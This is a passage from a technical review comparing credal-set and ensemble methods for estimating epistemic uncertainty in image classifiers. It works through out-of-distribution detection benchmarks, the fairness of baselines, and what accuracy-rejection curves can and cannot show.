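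$$\mathrm{EU}(Q) = \frac12\max_{p,q\in Q}\ \frac12\sum_{k}\lvert p_k-q_k\rvert .$$

They define total and aleatoric uncertainty independently, rather than obtaining either by subtraction. The aleatoric uncertainty of a single distribution is its distance from complete certainty, which equals 1 minus its highest probability. A credal set contains many distributions, so its aleatoric uncertainty is a range of values. Total uncertainty is 1 minus the highest lower probability of any class. For the weather set it is 0.8, because the highest lower probability is 0.2.

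The epistemic measure does not change when the set shifts, so it passes the test that the entropy difference fails. González-García and colleagues prove that it is half of maximum mean imprecision for the same set, so the two always rank inputs identically, and the advance is in how the value is computed. If the credal set is the convex hull of M members, the farthest pair of distributions is always a pair of members, so the program only has to compare pairs of members. Ten members take 45 comparisons, regardless of the number of classes. In the weather example, the second and third forecasts are farthest apart, at 0.6, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.3.

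The authors tested the measures using accuracy-rejection curves on 64 tabular datasets. For each dataset they trained ten random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) with random settings, took the convex hull of their predictions and rejected the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. The monotonicity ratio in the table is the share of steps along the curve at which accuracy did not fall. Time is the number of seconds needed to score the whole test set.

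| Epistemic measure | AUARC, ten classes or fewer | Monotonicity ratio | Time | AUARC, more than ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Hartley | 87.1 | 65.9 | 8.7 | – |
| Entropy difference | 79.5 | 46.7 | 9.3 | 84.5 |
| Distance-based | 86.8 | 64.6 | 0.004 | 89.8 |

With the entropy difference, accuracy fell at more than half of the steps, so rejecting the supposedly most uncertain inputs often removed correct predictions. The two-class example suggests why. The entropy difference sends a photograph that both members classify as a cat, with confidences of 0.6 and 1.0, to the expert before one on which they predict different animals. The distance-based measure nearly matches the generalized Hartley measure and takes about a two-thousandth of the time. Only five of the 64 datasets have more than ten classes, so the last column is weak evidence. The tests also include no measure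 for collections, so they show which credal measure to use but not whether to use a credal set.

González-García and colleagues report a case in which their uncertainty measures fail. They built a credal set from vision transformers trained to different levels of relative likelihood, then added one member that gives probability 1 to the same class for every image. The accuracy-rejection curves reversed on both Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, so rejecting more inputs lowered accuracy.

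This happens because the largest distance depends on only two distributions. For almost every image, the constant member is as far as possible from a confident member that predicts another class, so the score is close to its maximum. The score drops slightly only when the good members are less confident and give a little probability to the constant member's class. The images on which the good members are most confident therefore get the highest uncertainty and are removed first.

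A small calculation shows why the other measures degrade less. Suppose ten good members are each certain of one class, and the constant member is certain of a class that none of them predicts. Mutual information is 0.44 bits if the ten agree and 1.35 bits if they split evenly between two classes. The entropy difference and the generalized Hartley measure both rise from 1 bit in the first case to 1.58 bits in the second. The largest distance is 1 in both cases, so it does not reflect whether the good members agree.

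The constant member is a harder test than the overconfident member in the credal-wrapper experiments because it is wrong about most familiar images. González-García and colleagues attribute the failure to the credal set because it included a network that no longer had any connection to the data. That is fair, but users of these measures need a way to exclude such networks. A threshold on relative likelihood would exclude this one, as would credal ensembling if it discards the members farthest from the average.

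### Comparisons that rest on one pair of formulas

Most of the published evidence for credal detection comes from comparing the entropy difference with mutual information. In the controlled study, the entropy difference had the lowest average AUROC of the credal measures over the eight detection tests, and mutual information had the second lowest of the collection measures. Comparing these two measures therefore provides little evidence about how credal sets and collections compare in general.

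The wrapper's gains are the most open to the objection that they come from the uncertainty measure, because the wrapper changes only how predictions are processed. On CIFAR10 against SVHN, it raised the score of ResNet50 ensembles by 4.19 points. In the controlled study, a plain deep ensemble on the same pair gained 1.3 points when the entropy difference replaced mutual information and 5.1 points when the Wasserstein measure did. A better measure might therefore have let the plain ensemble match or beat the wrapper. The study does not prove this, because its ensembles had more room to improve, with a starting mutual-information score of 78.2 compared with 89.6 in the wrapper experiments. Anyone who still has the wrapper's stored predictions could settle the question by rescoring them, without new training.

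A different uncertainty measure might also help credal methods. Credal deep ensembles scored slightly higher on the CIFAR pairs with the generalized Hartley measure than with the entropy difference, so a fair comparison would improve the measure for both them and ordinary deep ensembles. Their networks are also trained differently from ordinary ones, and the measure may explain only part of their lead. That lead was almost seven points on CIFAR10 against SVHN, more than a deep ensemble gained from any change of measure in the controlled study. On CIFAR10 against Tiny-ImageNet it was 1.2 points, well within the range that a change of measure can produce.

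Löhr and colleagues avoid the mismatch when they compare credal methods with each other, because they score every method by the entropy difference. But the best methods scored so close together that a different measure could easily reverse their order.

In the controlled study, credal sets built from intervals around existing predictions had an advantage of 0.3 to 1.3 points when each side used its better formula. The study did not test convex hulls or methods that train their members to disagree.

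## Whether the gains hold against common, well-built baselines

A credal method can also win because its baseline was poorly trained. Several papers have tested how well an ensemble of ResNet18s trained on CIFAR10 detects images of house numbers when scored by mutual information. The AUROC of this baseline was 78.2 in the 2026 comparison of sets and distributions, 87.4 in the credal-wrapper experiments and 94.8 in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues.

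Hofman and colleagues' ensemble had ten members instead of five, but going from five to ten ResNet50s raised the score by only 1.3 points in the wrapper experiments, so most of the difference must come from training. They used a version of ResNet18 adapted to images of 32 by 32 pixels and trained it for 200 epochs. Their plain ensemble scored six points higher than the wrapped ensemble in the original experiments (88.6). The benchmark is therefore a good place to check whether credal methods still help when the ensemble is strong.

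### A benchmark with stronger ensembles

Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods with an ordinary single network on ImageNet, and they added three more methods on CIFAR10. The ImageNet networks were ResNet50s that started from public pretrained weights and trained for another 20 epochs. The team repeated everything with three random seeds and used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images in each test.

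Each method used the measure of epistemic uncertainty from the paper that introduced it. The deep ensemble and the sampled Bayesian networks used mutual information, while the wrapper, credal ensembling and relative likelihood used the entropy difference. A single network has no members to compare, so its score must come from its one predicted distribution.

The benchmark is not fully independent. Löhr and three colleagues proposed credal relative likelihood, and three of those four also worked on the benchmark. Other groups proposed the wrapper, credal ensembling and the imprecise Bayesian network.

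The table gives AUROCs in percent. For ImageNet, the near score is the average over SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far score is the average over Textures and iNaturalist. For CIFAR10, the near score uses CIFAR100, and the far score is the average over house numbers, MNIST handwritten digits, textures and scene photographs.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR10, near | CIFAR10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
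| Single network | 77.7 ± 0.2 | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 87.2 ± 0.1 | 91.2 ± 1.4 |
| MC dropout | 77.3 ± 0.3 | 78.0 ± 0.3 | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 89.4 ± 0.5 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 74.8 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 0.1 | 82.8 ± 0.5 | 83.5 ± 1.5 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.5 ± 0.6 | 82.1 ± 0.5 | 86.8 ± 0.0 | 90.1 ± 1.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 ± 0.1 | 82.0 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 0.1 | 92.8 ± 0.3 |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 ± 0.1 | 82.8 ± 0.1 | 91.8 ± 0.1 | 95.2 ± 0.2 |
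| Credal ensembling | 80.0 ± 0.1 | 82.5 ± 0.2 | 91.8 ± 0.1 | 95.1 ± 0.2 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 80.6 ± 0.1 | 82.7 ± 0.1 | 91.7 ± 0.0 | 95.1 ± 0.3 |
| Imprecise Bayesian network | 80.0 ± 0.1 | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 87.2 ± 0.4 | 89.8 ± 1.0 |
| Interval network | 75.4 ± 0.6 | 75.5 ± 0.4 | 75.3 ± 2.3 | 81.2 ± 3.7 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 67.8 ± 0.2 | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 60.0 ± 1.8 |

Credal methods hold the top four places in the benchmark on both ImageNet tests and the top three on both CIFAR10 tests. Hofman and colleagues describe the leaders as a mixture of credal and distribution-based methods. That description is fair for far OOD data on ImageNet, where the top six methods score within a point of each other, but it understates the credal lead on the other three tests.

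The comparison between the wrapper and the deep ensemble is the most informative because both use the same ten trained networks, so any gap must come from how the predictions are scored. For ImageNet, the wrapper leads by 1.7 points on near data and 0.8 on far data. For CIFAR10, it leads by 1.7 and 2.4. All four margins are larger than the two methods' spreads added together, though a spread estimated from three runs can easily be wrong by half.

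The gain therefore holds with a much stronger ensemble. In the original experiments, the wrapper added 1.2 points to ResNet18 ensembles on both house numbers and Tiny-ImageNet. With the stronger ensemble, it added at least as much on CIFAR10. On the far CIFAR10 data, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%. On the far ImageNet data, it fell only from 18.0% to 17.2%, which few users would notice.

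Credal ensembling scores within 0.3 points of the wrapper on every test. One method uses a convex hull and the other a set of intervals, so their similar scores suggest that the set's exact shape matters little and that most of the gain comes from replacing mutual information with the entropy difference.

Most credal papers leave out some low-compute methods that do surprisingly well on ImageNet. The Laplace approximation needs one trained network and comes within 0.7 points of the wrapper on far data. A single network with temperature scaling scores 78.8 on near data, slightly above the deep ensemble, and 80.3 on far data. Neither method does as well on CIFAR10, where the Laplace approximation is worse than the single network it starts from.

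### Credal methods that fell below a single network

The interval network and efficient credal prediction scored below the single network on all four tests.

It is unclear which published method the interval network represents. Hofman and colleagues cite the CreINNs paper for it, but they describe it as having an "interval head", which sounds more like a member of a credal deep ensemble, where only the final layer differs from an ordinary network. Their implementation appendix doesn't cover it, so readers have to look for its settings in the public code. Their tables label it CreNet, the same label Löhr and colleagues used for credal deep ensembles. With CIFAR100 as the unfamiliar data, "CreNet" scored 75.3 in Hofman and colleagues' paper and 91.2 in Löhr and colleagues'. Because the two may be different methods, the lower score is poor evidence against credal deep ensembles.

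Efficient credal prediction starts from one trained network and calculates how far each class's probability could move before the predictor's likelihood fell below a threshold. This avoids training an ensemble, but on CIFAR10 the method's score was only ten points better than guessing at detecting far out-of-distribution data. The threshold was 0.5, following experiments in the paper that proposed the method. This low threshold may partly explain the weak result, since lowering the threshold also worsened detection in the relative-likelihood experiments.

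Very low scores in a benchmark this wide may also come from faulty code or bad settings. Natural posterior networks, which predict a distribution over distributions directly, scored 22.0 on far CIFAR10 data. This means that in most pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, they gave the familiar one the higher uncertainty. A score so far below guessing suggests that something went wrong.

### Rebuilding the imprecise Bayesian network

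The imprecise Bayesian network nearly matched the wrapper on ImageNet but was no better than a single network on CIFAR10. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) claimed that it quantifies uncertainty better than one Bayesian network or an ensemble of them. The benchmark supports the claim about one Bayesian network, with gains of 4.4 to 6.3 points over the variational network. It does not test the claim about ensembles because it includes no ensemble of Bayesian networks.

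Caprio and colleagues compared their method only with Bayesian ones. They argue that comparing it with other methods would be hard to justify or unfair, because those methods have no equivalent of a prior, which expresses initial knowledge. This argument has some merit if the aim is to study how priors affect a result. But a user who wants to detect unfamiliar images has no reason to care whether a method has a prior, and AUROC can rank any method that gives each image a score.

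The paper on imprecise Bayesian networks cites a finding that deep ensembles were the best available method for separating kinds of uncertainty on ImageNet, and treats its own win over ensembles of Bayesian networks as further support for its method. But a deep ensemble consists of ordinary networks, which can be much better than variational ones. On CIFAR10, the deep ensemble beat the imprecise Bayesian network by about three points on both near and far data.

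Nobody outside the original team can check whether the CIFAR10 result reflects the method or the rebuilding of it. Löhr and colleagues contacted its authors several times without getting an answer. With no code to consult, they and Hofman and colleagues each chose the priors themselves:

| | Relative-likelihood experiments | Later benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks | 20 | 10 |
| Prior means | between −1 and 1 | 0 |
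| Prior standard deviations on CIFAR10 | 0.1 to 2 | 0.1 to 3 |
| Samples per network | 1 | 20, averaged |
| AUROC on CIFAR100 | 88.0 | 87.2 |

The two versions differ in almost every setting but score within a point of each other, so one unlucky choice of priors is less likely to explain the weak result. However, the teams share members and both approximated the posterior by variational inference, so they could have made the same mistake.

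Löhr and colleagues may also have made the priors almost irrelevant, even though their method's main idea is to vary the prior. Variational training adds a penalty that pulls each weight's distribution towards its prior, and they multiplied this penalty by 10⁻⁷. If the rest of the loss is an average over images, as is usual, the correct factor for CIFAR10's 50,000 training images is 1/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the penalty would have had 1/200 of its correct strength.

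The better result on ImageNet may be because the variational networks there started from the weights of a good pretrained network, with a standard deviation of only 0.001 around each weight, while those on CIFAR10 were trained from scratch. It is not entirely clear where the ImageNet priors are centred, because Hofman and colleagues say that all ten are centred on zero but also refer to a set-up that centres them on the pretrained weights.

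### Credal deep ensembles against a stronger opponent

In the original experiments with ResNet50s, credal deep ensembles beat a plain ensemble by almost seven points on house numbers. No table compares them with a plain ensemble as strong as the benchmark's, but a rough comparison across papers is possible. Löhr and colleagues rebuilt credal deep ensembles with the same ResNet18 code, number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay that the benchmark later used.

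| Unfamiliar images | Plain ensemble of 10 | Credal deep ensemble of 20 | Credal wrapper on 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.8 | 94.3 | 95.7 |
| Scene photographs | 89.7 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR100 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 |

The credal deep ensemble has twice as many members as the plain one, but it trails slightly on house numbers and leads by only one or two points on the other datasets. The seven-point lead evidently depended in part on a plain ensemble that scored only 89.6. The smaller leads are similar to the original 1.2-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet, so they may be closer to what a user should expect.

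The rebuilt version could also be worse than the original. Löhr and colleagues translated the published code from TensorFlow to PyTorch and gave every method the same training settings, the best they found for each dataset. A network that outputs intervals may need different settings.

Hofman and colleagues did not include CreDRO in their benchmark. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* presents it as an improvement on relying on random seeds, but the wrapper and credal ensembling get all their disagreement from random seeds and reach about 95 on far CIFAR10 data in the benchmark. CreDRO may improve on that, but a comparison with a plain ensemble that scores in the eighties would not show it.

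### Changing the measure but not the networks

Hofman and colleagues also checked how much their results depend on the uncertainty measure. For the methods that produce a collection of distributions, nine on CIFAR10 and eight on ImageNet, they scored the same predictions with mutual information, a measure based on the Brier score (a squared-error loss for probabilities), and a measure based on the zero-one loss (which counts only whether the predicted class is right).

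The Brier version is the same as label-wise variance. The zero-one version compares each member's highest probability with the probability that the member gives to the ensemble's chosen class ĉ:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{0/1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\max_k p_{m,k} - p_{m,\hat c}\Big).$$

Suppose three members give cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and the rest to dog. The ensemble predicts cat, and the first two members contribute nothing to the score because they also predict cat. The third predicts dog and contributes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the average over the three members is a score of 0.13. If the third member had given cat 0.51 instead, the score would have been zero, even though the members would still differ widely in confidence.

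The deep ensemble's AUROCs were as follows:

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Mutual information | Brier score | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 / CIFAR100 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR10 / MNIST | 93.9 | 93.0 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR10 / SVHN | 94.8 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR10 / Textures | 93.0 | 92.1 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR10 / Places | 89.7 | 88.9 | 79.6 |
| ImageNet / SSB-hard | 71.7 | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| ImageNet / NINCO | 84.9 | 78.7 | 78.0 |
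| ImageNet / Textures | 82.5 | 79.7 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet / iNaturalist | 81.5 | 78.5 | 75.3 |

Mutual information is the best of the three measures on every dataset, as it is for almost every other method. The zero-one measure loses five to ten points because ensemble members usually agree on the class, even for unfamiliar images, and all the images they agree on tie at zero. The loss is larger for methods whose members are more alike. For example, BatchEnsemble fell from 81.8 to 55.0 on ImageNet against NINCO.

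The choice of measure can also change which method performs better. On NINCO, the Laplace approximation beat the deep ensemble by 2.1 points with mutual information and lost by 2.9 with the Brier measure. Hofman and colleagues conclude that researchers should state a benchmark's measure as explicitly as its method. For selective prediction, they found the three measures nearly interchangeable.

The ablation rules out the possibility that the credal methods lead only because the benchmark gave the deep ensemble the worst of several common measures. It does not include the Wasserstein measure, which added 5.1 points to a much weaker ensemble in the comparison of sets and distributions. The wrapper leads by at most 2.4 points in the benchmark, so half of the Wasserstein gain would close the gap. Hofman and colleagues also left the credal methods out of the ablation, so it does not show how much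 a better credal measure would add.

### How researchers set up the baselines

The main detection experiments differ in several settings that affect how strong the competitors are:

| | Credal wrapper | Credal deep ensembles | Relative likelihood | Sets and distributions | Large benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | no plain ensemble | 5 | 10 |
| Samples from a variational network | 5 | 10 | not tested | 10 | 100 |
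| Laplace approximation | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | tested |
| Repeated runs | 15 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

**Ensemble size** favours neither plain nor credal ensembles once there are about five members. Both had the same number of members in each direct comparison, so size would matter only if one type gained more from extra members. In the wrapper experiments on house numbers, wrapping helped an ensemble of three ResNet50s only about half as much as an ensemble of ten, so a test with three members would understate the benefit of wrapping.

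**The dropout rate** probably favours credal methods and ensembles over MC dropout. Hofman and colleagues switched off half of the activations, and their dropout network was worse than the single network at detecting unfamiliar CIFAR10 images. Such a high rate can harm performance because each prediction uses only the remaining units. But a rate of 10% worked well in the credal-deep-ensemble experiments and badly in the distillation experiments, so a fair comparison would need to tune the rate separately for each network.

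MC dropout's weakness also depends on the test. The benchmark's dropout network scored 94.5 on CIFAR10 against handwritten digits, slightly above the deep ensemble's 93.9, but it was more than six points behind on CIFAR100. Testing only on digits could therefore make dropout look like the better method.

**Variational networks** are at a similar disadvantage. Hofman and colleagues used one prior width for each dataset, 0.5 on CIFAR10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The CIFAR10 network scored almost eight points below an ordinary one on far data. A Bayesian version that does so much worse than the ordinary network was probably not trained adequately, which favours every method built from ordinary networks. Too few samples is a less likely cause, because the benchmark drew 100 per image.

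**Shared pretrained weights** affect credal methods and their baselines differently from paper to paper. In the benchmark, the ImageNet members start from the same pretrained weights, which probably hurts both the deep ensemble and the wrapper and favours the single network and the Laplace approximation over them. This may also help explain why wrapping gained only 0.8 points on far ImageNet data. Relative likelihood has a small advantage here because the constant in its final layer still gives each member a different start, and it had the highest near score of all the methods.

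The ImageNet experiment with credal deep ensembles compared the methods on less equal terms. The credal members trained for longer and at a higher learning rate than the plain ones, which favours the credal ensemble because its members had more opportunity to diverge from one another.

Leaving out the Laplace approximation as a baseline favours credal methods on ImageNet, where Laplace matched the deep ensemble in the benchmark. The omission probably makes no difference on CIFAR10, where Laplace did worse than a single network. However, the benchmark's appendix doesn't describe how the team set up Laplace, so how well it could do on CIFAR10 is uncertain.

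Some credal methods benefit from settings chosen on the test data. Löhr and colleagues tried several thresholds for relative likelihood on their OOD datasets and reported the best, which was 1. They also tried different shares of outlying predictions for credal ensembling to discard, and found it best to discard none. Hofman and colleagues reused both values and tested partly on the same datasets. The deep ensemble had no setting chosen this way. The bias is probably small because both values are at the ends of their ranges rather than finely tuned numbers in between. The wrapper has no such setting and performs just as well.

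Credal ensembling with 20 networks scored 95.5 on house numbers when it kept all the networks' predictions, 95.0 when it dropped the farthest 20% and 93.7 when it dropped 80%. The most extreme predictions therefore helped detect unfamiliar images, although they are also the ones that a single bad network could spoil.

Re-running competing methods instead of copying their scores makes a comparison fairer in one respect. Hofman and colleagues and Löhr and colleagues implemented every method themselves, so all methods shared the same data and largely the same network and training. Copied scores would have been almost meaningless, because plain ensembles from different laboratories differ by more than 16 points on the same test. However, a team may understand its own method better than the competing ones. In the benchmark, this would favour relative likelihood, but the wrapper, which comes from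 another group, matches or beats it on three of the four tests.

Numerical shortcuts may slightly disadvantage credal methods. Löhr and colleagues found the largest and smallest entropy in each credal set with a general-purpose optimizer that starts from the average prediction and improves it step by step. This reliably finds the largest entropy, because entropy has a single peak over the set. The smallest entropy lies at one of the set's corners, and the optimizer can stop at a corner where entropy is lower than at neighbouring corners but not the lowest in the set. The reported entropy difference would then be too small for some images, which would add noise to the ranking of credal methods.

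## What accuracy-rejection curves show

The credal wrapper outperforms a strong ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, but not at detecting mistakes. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the plain deep ensemble had the best accuracy-rejection score on ImageNet, and the wrapper scored slightly lower with the same ten networks. The leading scores are close together, partly because this test can't produce large differences between accurate classifiers.

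### How much room the test leaves

Suppose a classifier gets a share e of its test images wrong. If it rejects images at random, its accuracy stays at 1 − e however many it rejects, so the AUARC is also 1 − e. A perfect ranking would reject every mistake before any correct prediction. After it has rejected a share r smaller than e, the correct predictions make up (1 − e)/(1 − r) of the images left. Once r reaches e, accuracy is 1. The area under this curve is

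$$\int_0^e \frac{1-e}{1-r}\,dr + (1-e) = (1-e)\,\big[1-\ln(1-e)\big].$$

Any uncertainty score that does better than chance falls between these two values:

| Error rate | Random rejection | Perfect ranking | Room between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.979 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.995 | 0.095 |
| 5% | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.049 |
| 2% | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.020 |

A more accurate classifier has a larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) even if it ranks its mistakes no better. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 5% and its uncertainty scores achieve 80% of the possible gain over random rejection, which gives an AUARC of 0.989. A second classifier has an error rate of 3% and achieves only 70% of the possible gain, but its AUARC is 0.991. A comparison based only on AUARC would favor the second classifier, even though its uncertainty scores are worse.

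One way to separate the two effects is to report the share of the possible gain:

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{AUARC}-(1-e)}{-(1-e)\ln(1-e)} .$$

An accuracy-rejection curve reflects both a model's accuracy and how well its uncertainty score ranks its mistakes. One way to isolate the ranking is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. Another is to compute the AUROC for separating mistakes from correct predictions, which depends only on the order of the scores. The cleanest way is to keep the predictions fixed and change only the uncertainty score, so that the error rate is the same in both cases.

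AUARC also depends heavily on how many mistakes a classifier makes among its most certain predictions. In a large test set of N images, a mistake lowers the AUARC by about −ln(u)/N, where u is the share of images that the score ranks as more certain than the misclassified one. If 90% of the images rank as more certain, the mistake lowers it by 0.11/N. If only 1% do, the drop is 4.6/N, or 44 times as much. A hospital that can send a tenth of its cases to a specialist would learn more from the accuracy at a rejection rate of 10% than from the whole area.

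### Six scores for the same predictions

Wang and colleagues kept the predictions fixed when they compared sets with distributions, so any difference in the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) comes from the ranking. The table gives the AUARC in percent on ordinary test images, averaged over the six model families.

| Measure | CIFAR10 | Camelyon17 | SeaShip | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
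| Mutual information | 98.07 | 96.02 | 98.87 | 99.01 | 99.50 |
| Label-wise variance | 98.15 | 96.25 | 98.99 | 99.10 | 99.52 |
| Wasserstein measure | 98.23 | 96.33 | 99.04 | 99.12 | 99.53 |
| Entropy difference | 97.64 | 95.94 | 98.48 | 98.74 | 99.44 |
| Generalized Hartley | 98.22 | 96.33 | 99.03 | 99.12 | 99.53 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 98.19 | 96.33 | 99.01 | 99.11 | 99.53 |

The best collection measure, Wasserstein, and the best credal measure, generalized Hartley, are practically tied. Wasserstein has the most net wins on all five datasets, but it never leads generalized Hartley by more than 0.01 percentage points, or one more correct prediction for every 10,000 images kept. The credal set's small advantage in out-of-distribution detection, when each side used its better formula, does not appear in this test.

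The usual pairing gives a clearer result, in favour of the ensemble. Mutual information gives a larger area than the entropy difference on every dataset, by 0.06 to 0.43 points. These gaps look small because the areas are all close to 100. Subtracting the area from 100 gives the average error rate along the curve, which on CIFAR10 is 1.93% for mutual information, 2.36% for the entropy difference and 1.77% for the Wasserstein measure. The entropy difference therefore has an average error rate a third higher than the Wasserstein measure on CIFAR10, and more than 50% higher on the ship photographs.

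The measures' results group by formula rather than by how uncertainty is represented. With two classes, label-wise variance, the Wasserstein measure, the generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision depend only on how far apart the members' probabilities are. All four beat both entropy-based measures, the entropy difference and mutual information, on every dataset. If one member gives a class a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, the entropy difference is low because every distribution between those two has high entropy. The classifier may then reject this near coin-toss later than many safer predictions, and a mistake reduces the area under the curve more the later it is rejected. Mutual information has a milder form of the same weakness and comes second to last on all five datasets.

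Numerical error is not to blame for the entropy difference's poor results. Camelyon17 has two classes, tumour and normal tissue, and Wang and colleagues point out that an exact formula exists for that case. The entropy difference still came last there. (The generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision have identical results on Camelyon17, as they must with two classes.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection reveals differences between representations more readily than rejection does, because different scores often reject the same images, all the scores use the same underlying model, and accuracy is high before any rejection. The arithmetic above supports the last reason. If their CIFAR10 deep ensembles were 93% accurate, roughly what ensembles of ResNet18s reached in the distillation experiments, the possible areas would run from 93.0 to 99.7. The entropy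 difference, with an area of 97.90 for deep ensembles, would then achieve 73% of the possible gain, mutual information (98.28) 78% and the Wasserstein measure (98.45) 81%. On that scale, the differences in ranking are not negligible.

The model family affects the area more than the measure does. On the ship photographs, with the Wasserstein measure, deep ensembles reached 99.71 and variational inference 96.76. On CIFAR10, masked ensembles reached 98.64 and deep ensembles 98.45. The area depends on both accuracy and ranking, so these comparisons don't show that masked ensembles have better uncertainty estimates. The Camelyon17 results are the least reliable because MC dropout averaged about 91, with a spread of 12 points between runs. The other five families averaged between 96 and 98.

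### The same networks as an ensemble and as a credal set

Hofman and colleagues let each method make its own predictions and ranked the images by total uncertainty. Their AUARCs, in percent, have a spread of at most 0.1 over three runs for every method in this table:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 93.5 | 99.7 |
| Imprecise Bayesian network | 93.4 | 98.8 |
| Credal ensembling | 93.1 | 99.7 |
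| Credal wrapper | 93.0 | 99.7 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 93.0 | 98.2 |
| Single network | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 92.7 | 99.6 |
| MC dropout | 92.1 | 99.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 91.6 | 99.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4 | 99.4 |

CIFAR10 can't distinguish the leading methods because they all score close to the maximum. At an error rate of 5%, a perfect ranking would score 99.9, only 0.2 points more than the deep ensemble, credal ensembling and the wrapper each score.

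ImageNet leaves more room for improvement, but only six of the 23 methods beat the single network there. One of the six, deep deterministic uncertainty, has no measure of total uncertainty, so the benchmark used the entropy of its one predicted distribution instead. It scored 92.8, just above the single network. Hofman and colleagues conclude that the choice between sets and distributions matters less for this task than how the underlying ensemble is built.

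Higher accuracy alone could explain the deep ensemble's lead over the single network. The summary results don't include accuracies, but suppose the single network classified 80% of the ImageNet images correctly. Its area of 92.7 would then mean it achieved 71% of the possible gain from rejection. An ensemble that achieved the same share would need an accuracy of about 81.8% to reach an area of 93.5. Averaging ten networks could plausibly improve accuracy by 1.8 points, though that is perhaps a little high for networks that started from the same pretrained weights.

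Temperature scaling shows how much the ranking alone can matter. It changes a trained network's probabilities but never the predicted class. Accuracy before any rejection therefore stays the same, so the drop from 92.7 to 91.4 must come entirely from the order in which the classifier rejects images. This 1.3-point loss is larger than the deep ensemble's lead over the single network.

The comparison between the deep ensemble and the wrapper involves two differences, although both use the same ten trained networks:

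- The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average probability, while the wrapper uses the intersection probability.
- The ensemble ranks images by the entropy of its average prediction, while the wrapper uses the largest entropy in its credal set.

Credal ensembling shows which difference matters more. Its ten networks have the same kind of training as the deep ensemble's, and because it discards no members, it also predicts with their average, so the two methods differ only in the score. Its area under the curve is 93.1, so ranking by the largest entropy in the set accounts for about 0.4 of the wrapper's 0.5-point deficit. The remaining 0.1 could come from the intersection probability or from the slightly larger interval set.

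An invented example with two classes shows why the largest entropy may be a worse guide to mistakes. For one photograph, nine members give cat a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.4. For another, five give it 0.9 and five give it 0.1.

| | Average for cat | Entropy of the average | Largest entropy in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine members at 0.9, one at 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.61 bits | 1 bit |
| Five members at 0.9, five at 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

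The ensemble's averaged probabilities give its prediction a 15% chance of being wrong for the first photograph and a 50% chance for the second, so the entropy of the average is higher for the second. The largest entropy in the credal set is the same for both photographs, because both sets contain an even split. One member that disagrees with the rest is enough to put an even split in the set, but it rarely changes the ensemble's prediction, which comes from the average.

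In out-of-distribution detection, sensitivity to a single dissenting member can be useful, because members may disagree on an unfamiliar image when they have no basis for a prediction. The formulas also differ in that task, where the ensemble uses mutual information and the wrapper uses the entropy difference. The reversal therefore comes from applying four formulas to the same ten predictions. It doesn't show that the networks are better as an ensemble for one purpose and as a credal set for the other. A user who has those predictions can reject by the entropy of the average and flag unfamiliar images by the entropy difference, without training anything new.

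Credal relative likelihood trains an ensemble but predicts the class with its best-fitting network alone, so it loses the accuracy that comes from averaging. That probably explains why its area on ImageNet only matches the single network's, even though it had the highest score on near out-of-distribution images. On CIFAR10 it beats the single network by 0.3 points. If its best-fitting network and the single network are equally accurate, its credal set must have improved the ranking of images by uncertainty there.

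The Bayesian approximations also rank differently on the two tests, so a method's result on one is a poor guide to its result on the other. The variational network did worse than a single network at detecting near out-of-distribution images on ImageNet, but it does better at rejection. The Laplace approximation matched the deep ensemble on far out-of-distribution images but is 1.9 points behind it at rejection.

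### Rejecting by total or by epistemic uncertainty

Wang and colleagues reject images by epistemic uncertainty to test how well each method estimates it. They expect a classifier with good epistemic estimates to be more uncertain about the images it gets wrong. Hofman and colleagues use total uncertainty because the goal of selective prediction is to find likely mistakes, whatever causes them.

Suppose an ensemble classifies 100 images. Eighty are clear, and it gets them all right. Ten are digits that could equally be a 1 or a 7. More training data would not improve its predictions for these, so their epistemic uncertainty is zero, but it gets five wrong. The last ten are unusual, and its members' confidence levels differ, but the ensemble gets only two wrong. Its accuracy is 93%. If it rejects the ten images with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the unusual ones, it removes two mistakes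 and accuracy rises to 94.4%. If it rejects the ten with the highest total uncertainty, here the ambiguous digits, it removes five mistakes and accuracy rises to 97.8%.

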